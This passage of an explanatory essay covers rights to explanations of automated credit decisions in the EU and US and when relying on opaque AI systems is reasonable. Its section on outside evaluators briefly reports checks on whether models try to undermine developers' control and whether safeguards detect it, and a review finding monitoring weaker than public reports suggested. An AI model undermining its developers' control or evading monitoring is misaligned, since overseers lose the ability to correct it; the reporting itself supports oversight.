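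These figures are generous, because an explanation passed if some change to the facts it mentioned would work, even if it didn't say which change. Asking another model whether the stated reasons were correct hardly helped to find the bad explanations, but asking a strong model whether acting on those reasons would work did help.

A counterfactual computed from the rules themselves avoids this problem, because by definition the whole change it describes reverses the decision. Sometimes no such change is open to the person. Under the three sets of benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several causes could not be reversed by anything the applicant could reasonably change. (This counts combinations of facts, not real applicants.)

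### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Wachter and colleagues argued in their paper that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since found one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

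The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them significantly. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". Even if the system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how.

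A complex formula doesn't meet this duty, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile like CK's, the court suggested it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. But the court said the right's main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, rather than to give them advice.

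Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. CK may never see the formula, but the authority or a court can check whether Dun & Bradstreet's explanation is true.

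The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect someone and rely on the output of a system the Act classes as high-risk, which includes most credit scoring. The person can ask whoever made the decision to explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even if a member of staff made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

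The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says this amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit to 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements for high-risk AI* describes the new dates as applying to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement may not cover it.

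On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. For now, the GDPR gives a refused applicant in the EU a firmer basis for a claim.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to disclose the specific, actual reasons, including every principal one. Barocas and colleagues report that in practice lenders give no more than four. The official sample form includes reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

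Such a notice is much vaguer than a counterfactual. The lender needn't say how much more income would have been enough, or even whether the applicant's time at an address was too short or too long. Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. The official guidance suggests giving the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who barely passed.

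These methods can give the woman different reasons for the same refusal. She has 70 points for income and 20 for her years in the job. If people who only just passed average 85 and 15, her main shortfall against them is income. If all applicants average 72 and 40, her main shortfall against them is years in the job. Both methods are meant to identify what counted against her, not the easiest way for her to reach 100.

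That can be more useful than advice if she suspects discrimination or a mistake. A counterfactual identifies what is easiest to change, so it may draw attention away from a factor that mattered more but that she can't change. The duty to include every principal reason should also protect people from the kind of incomplete answer in the public housing example, at least when there are only a few reasons.

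The duty to give reasons is still in force. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which explained how the duty applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. The circular was guidance, so withdrawing it did not change the statute or Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the summary of the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists changes on three subjects, none of them the duty to give reasons.

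One of those changes does make the reasons less useful for contesting a decision. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the regulation stopped recognising disparate impact on 21 July 2026. Under that principle, a lending rule can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

### What a refused applicant can do with the answer

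None of these rights is likely to show the woman how the model works. If the bank tells her only that an income of 40,000 would have been enough, it might be using the rule in the example, or it might approve everyone who earns at least 40,000. The new job at 42,000 would get her the loan under the second rule but lose her 6 points under the first. To plan her next step, she needs to ask what else must stay the same, whether she could still be refused for another reason, and how long the answer will hold. The bank may not be obliged to answer all of these questions.

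She is in a stronger position if she wants to contest the decision. In the EU, the GDPR separately entitles her to see the personal data the bank holds about her and to have errors corrected. If the file wrongly lists a missed payment, she can prove the mistake with a bank statement, without knowing how many points it took off her score.

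## When is it reasonable to rely on a system one cannot inspect?

The woman can check the bank's records against her own, but the man with the swollen knee has nothing to compare the chatbot's advice with. Neither he nor the engineers who built the chatbot can follow how it produced that advice. Yet people rely on many things they can't explain, such as painkillers and lifts, and usually seem right to do so. Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to rely on an opaque computer system.

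### Reliability in place of understanding

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave one answer, *computational reliabilism*, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). It builds on an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Most people know little about how their eyes work, but what they see in daylight is usually there, so they are justified in believing it. Durán and Formanek argue that people are likewise justified in believing the results of a reliable computer simulation, even if no one can follow its steps. Durán later extended the theory to machine learning.

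By this standard alone, a belief could be justified by luck. Someone who finds an old calculator in a drawer may get the right answers from it without having any reason to expect them. As Schmidt and Blatt (2026) explain in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, computational reliabilism therefore also requires people to give reasons for thinking that the system is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

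- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program carries out the calculation its designers intended. Validation compares its results with the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Testers vary the assumptions or inputs and see whether the results hold up.
- *A history of successes and failures.* People look at how well the system, or others like it, worked before.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense.

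A hospital could assess a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs without knowing what rule the program had learned. It could compare the program's answers with biopsies, test it on photographs taken in different lighting, ask other hospitals about their experience with it, and have dermatologists review the results.

This approach has the advantage of not ruling out useful systems just because nobody can explain them. But Schmidt and Blatt doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use.

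### Is a good record enough?

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, but argues that a good record alone can't justify this trust. The record of deep learning in general is little help because most failed models go unreported. A particular model's score on test data is better evidence. However, training can produce many models that score equally well but behave very differently in use, and their opacity makes it hard to tell which will fail.

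Rare cases add to the problem because in many fields they are common together. Suppose people ask a chatbot about 1,000 rare complaints, each of which accounts for one question in 100,000. Together, these complaints make up 1% of all questions. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions would include about 100 on rare complaints, but about 900 of the 1,000 complaints would not come up.

Scientists trust a thermometer without checking every reading, but Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, different from those that support trust in instruments or human experts. Duede distinguishes instruments that use a physical regularity, such as the expansion of mercury in a thermometer, from those that follow a procedure based on a theory, such as computer simulations. People can often work out where either kind will stop working. A mercury thermometer, for example,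 is no use below about −39°C, where mercury freezes. Nobody has a comparable account of what a large network has learned, so it is much harder to predict where it will fail.

This is a strong argument against relying on a model in conditions unlike those of its tests. It is weaker for the firm that rechecks 300 invoices every week, because the firm tests the model on the same stream of invoices it uses the model to read. Duede also accepts that opacity doesn't matter when people can verify the output independently.

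Creel objects to treating opaque systems as mere instruments. Humphreys had suggested that when people can't remove a system's opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve the system by trial and error. Creel agrees that a record of success is important, but she argues that scientists also need transparency to explain what they study and to detect errors that the computer itself introduces.

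One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, where physicists considered using neural networks to choose which particle collisions to keep. Only about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second are kept. If a network threw away the signs of an unknown particle, its record might look as good as before, because nobody could examine the discarded data.

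Creel also reports that doctors often avoid diagnostic tools that give no reasons, even when the tools reduce errors. A reliabilist could reply that this is a mistake that harms patients. That seems right if the tools' track record covers patients like theirs. The physicists have a better reason to want transparency, because they are looking for things that no earlier test could have included.

### Reliable for whom?

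Schmidt and Blatt want to improve computational reliabilism rather than replace it. They point out that a person's belief never comes from the computer alone, because the person also has to interpret the output. Their main example is a robot that a German research project is developing to explore dangerous buildings. If its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more cautious.

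The robot also maps radiation, and the map is currently designed to detect radiation from solid objects. A police officer using it in a contaminated laboratory needs to know that the radiation might come from something else. Suppose the map is right in 95 of 100 places, and four of its five mistakes are among the ten places where the source isn't solid. An officer who trusts the map everywhere is right 95% of the time. An officer who ignores it in those ten places and trusts it in the other 90 is right in 89 of them, or about 99%. The map is therefore more reliable for an officer who knows where it often fails, even if she doesn't know how it works.

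Schmidt and Blatt also ask how reliable a system has to be. They use a well-known example in which a man goes to his bank on a Friday to make a deposit, sees long queues, and remembers that the bank also opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, he can reasonably trust his memory and go home. If missing it would be a disaster, he should check the opening hours first. Philosophers dispute whether the higher stakes change what he *knows* or only what he should do. Someone deciding whether to act on a computer's output doesn't have to settle that dispute, because on either view they need better evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

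Most users can't collect this evidence themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think that reliance usually depends on certifiers, institutions that check systems against recognised standards and remain open to public criticism. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems its developers expect, and what the developers have done about them. The certifier might also run something like a clinical trial with real users. So although their theory doesn't require a full explanation of each output, developers would still have to disclose a good deal to the certifier.

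### What a reliable decision can leave out

Even if certifiers had shown that the bank's scoring model was extremely accurate, the woman could still complain that she didn't know what to do next. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases this right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent and pursue their own interests within an institution. People need to know an institution's rules so they can plan for its decisions, and they need to know how it applied those rules so they can challenge its mistakes.

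This argument holds even if the system is reliable. If a model is right about 99% of applicants, the other 1% still need a way to show that it is wrong about them, and those it correctly refuses still need to know what they could change. But the argument applies mainly to people subject to an institution's power. The man chose to ask a chatbot about his knee and can ignore its reply, so his claim to an explanation is weaker than the woman's.

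The woman doesn't need to see the model's weights for this. But she might prefer a slightly less accurate model if she could plan for its decision. Comparing error rates would miss that preference.

### Are human minds any more transparent?

Someone who applies to a bank manager for a loan can't inspect the manager's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold one another. A judge has to give reasons for a sentence but doesn't have to explain what happened in their brain, and the stated reasons may not be the real causes of the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think AI decisions should also be explained in everyday terms, such as reasons and goals.

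Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is justified in some situations, and discussed automated transport as one area where this matters. It might be justified after a crash, for example. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, "it took her for a shadow" is the kind of reason a human driver might give, but engineers need to know more because every car with the same software may make the same mistake. They can also examine and change the software in ways that aren't possible with a driver.

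The comparison with humans is a good argument that reliance doesn't always require full transparency, but it doesn't show that people have equally good grounds for trusting a chatbot and a doctor. Patients have long experience of how doctors go wrong, and doctors have qualifications and colleagues and can lose their licences. Different doctors also make different mistakes. If 100 clinics each rely on their own doctor, a rare condition that one doctor misses may be familiar to another, but if they all rely on the same model, they may all miss it. A language model's stated reasons can't make up for these differences, because they often don't reflect how it reached its answer.

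### Relying on the user's judgement

Experienced people may also be able to use an opaque system well because they have good judgement. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue for this in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, mainly with soldiers in mind. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a situation when no rule gives the answer. They argue that people can use a system responsibly without fully understanding it if they have good character and judgement and know at least roughly what it does.

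In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, a program for spotting threats flags an unarmed person. Somebody watches the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing. If the same program controlled an autonomous weapon, the mistake could kill the person before anyone intervened. Wood and Rebera also describe judgement as a finite resource, which is a reason to be careful about how many decisions one operator has to review.

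The person watching the video succeeds because the video provides separate evidence and there is time to look at it. Good character wouldn't have been enough if the screen had shown only the word "threat". The man with the sore knee is closer to that situation. He knows how much his knee hurts and whether it is getting worse, and he should take that seriously, but he has no medical training to help him judge the chatbot's reply.

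### What the provider knows

An ordinary user has little evidence from any of the four sources of reasons. The company ran most of the validation tests and decides which results to publish. The man can do a rough robustness test by rewording his question, but the chatbot may give the same wrong answer each time. His history with it is a few conversations, and he never found out whether some of the answers were right. He depends on people he has never met for expert knowledge.

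Even an accurate test score is an average. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of medical questions right, where 98% of the questions are about common complaints and 2% are about rare ones. It could be right about 96% of the common complaints and only 46% of the rare ones. If the man has a rare complaint, the 95% is badly misleading, and he can't tell whether he has one without the diagnosis he is looking for.

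A user who cannot inspect a system needs someone else to inspect it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

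Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly criticise those redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter of an Anthropic report on chemical and biological weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its approach to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, though the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that banks don't choose their examiners. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. It also reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that in early October both companies were still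 seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. The table below combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

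| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
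| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

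In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

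A review from October shows why inside access matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They read the internal version of the company's report, though they did not yet have employee-like access. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report, however carefully, would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to find out.

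Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but made no redactions. It redacted a lot from METR's November work on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that this material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

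Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR has some independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

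Outside evaluators therefore give the public better evidence than the companies' own statements, but most of their evidence concerns severe risks and the companies' safeguards. The man with the knee could learn from it that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not how often the model mistakes an infected joint for a sprain.

### Directions, a diagnosis and a credit score

Relying on a system without understanding it is easiest to defend when the user can cheaply check the output. When they can't, the arguments above suggest four conditions:

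- The current version of the system has a good record on cases like the user's.
- Someone independent of the provider has checked that record.
- The user knows the main situations in which the system fails.
- The remaining risk is acceptable, given how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it.

If an institution uses the output to make a decision about someone, that person should also be able to find out the reasons and challenge them.

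A driver who follows navigation directions through a city meets these conditions fairly easily. She has used the app on hundreds of trips and knows that it sometimes misses a new one-way street. Road signs give her separate evidence, and a wrong turn usually delays her by a few minutes. She doesn't need to know how the app calculates a route. Her experience with the app is much less useful if it sends her over a mountain track in winter. She has probably never tested it on such roads, and she might discover a mistake only when she could no longer turn round. She should trust a "road closed" sign there over the app.

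Whether the man with the swollen knee can reasonably rely on the chatbot depends on what it advises. If it wrongly tells him to see a doctor today, he loses an afternoon. He can reasonably follow that advice on weak evidence, since the doctor will check it. If it wrongly tells him to wait, an infection could permanently damage the joint, so he needs stronger evidence to follow that advice.

Suppose he considers an untreated infection 200 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of infection is below one in 200. To show this with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, someone would have to follow about 600 people with similar symptoms whom the chatbot had told to wait, and find no infections among them. Unless he knows of such evidence, he shouldn't rely on the chatbot's advice to wait, however well it does on medical questions in general. He could accept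 much weaker evidence for an answer about how to fit a knee bandage.

A credit score is different because the bank relies on it, but a wrong refusal mostly harms the woman. The bank can compare the score with what happened to its loans, but only for the people it accepted. If it lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 default, it knows that 5% of its borrowers failed to repay, but not how many of the other 400 would have repaid. Its evidence is therefore weakest for people it refused, like her. It could improve this evidence by lending to a few applicants just below the cut-off and seeing whether they repay.

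A bank that makes thousands of loans can tolerate an occasional wrong refusal, so it may be reasonable for the bank to rely on a score that is right about most applicants. A woman applying for a loan has only one application and may know things about it that the bank doesn't, so she can reasonably doubt the same score.
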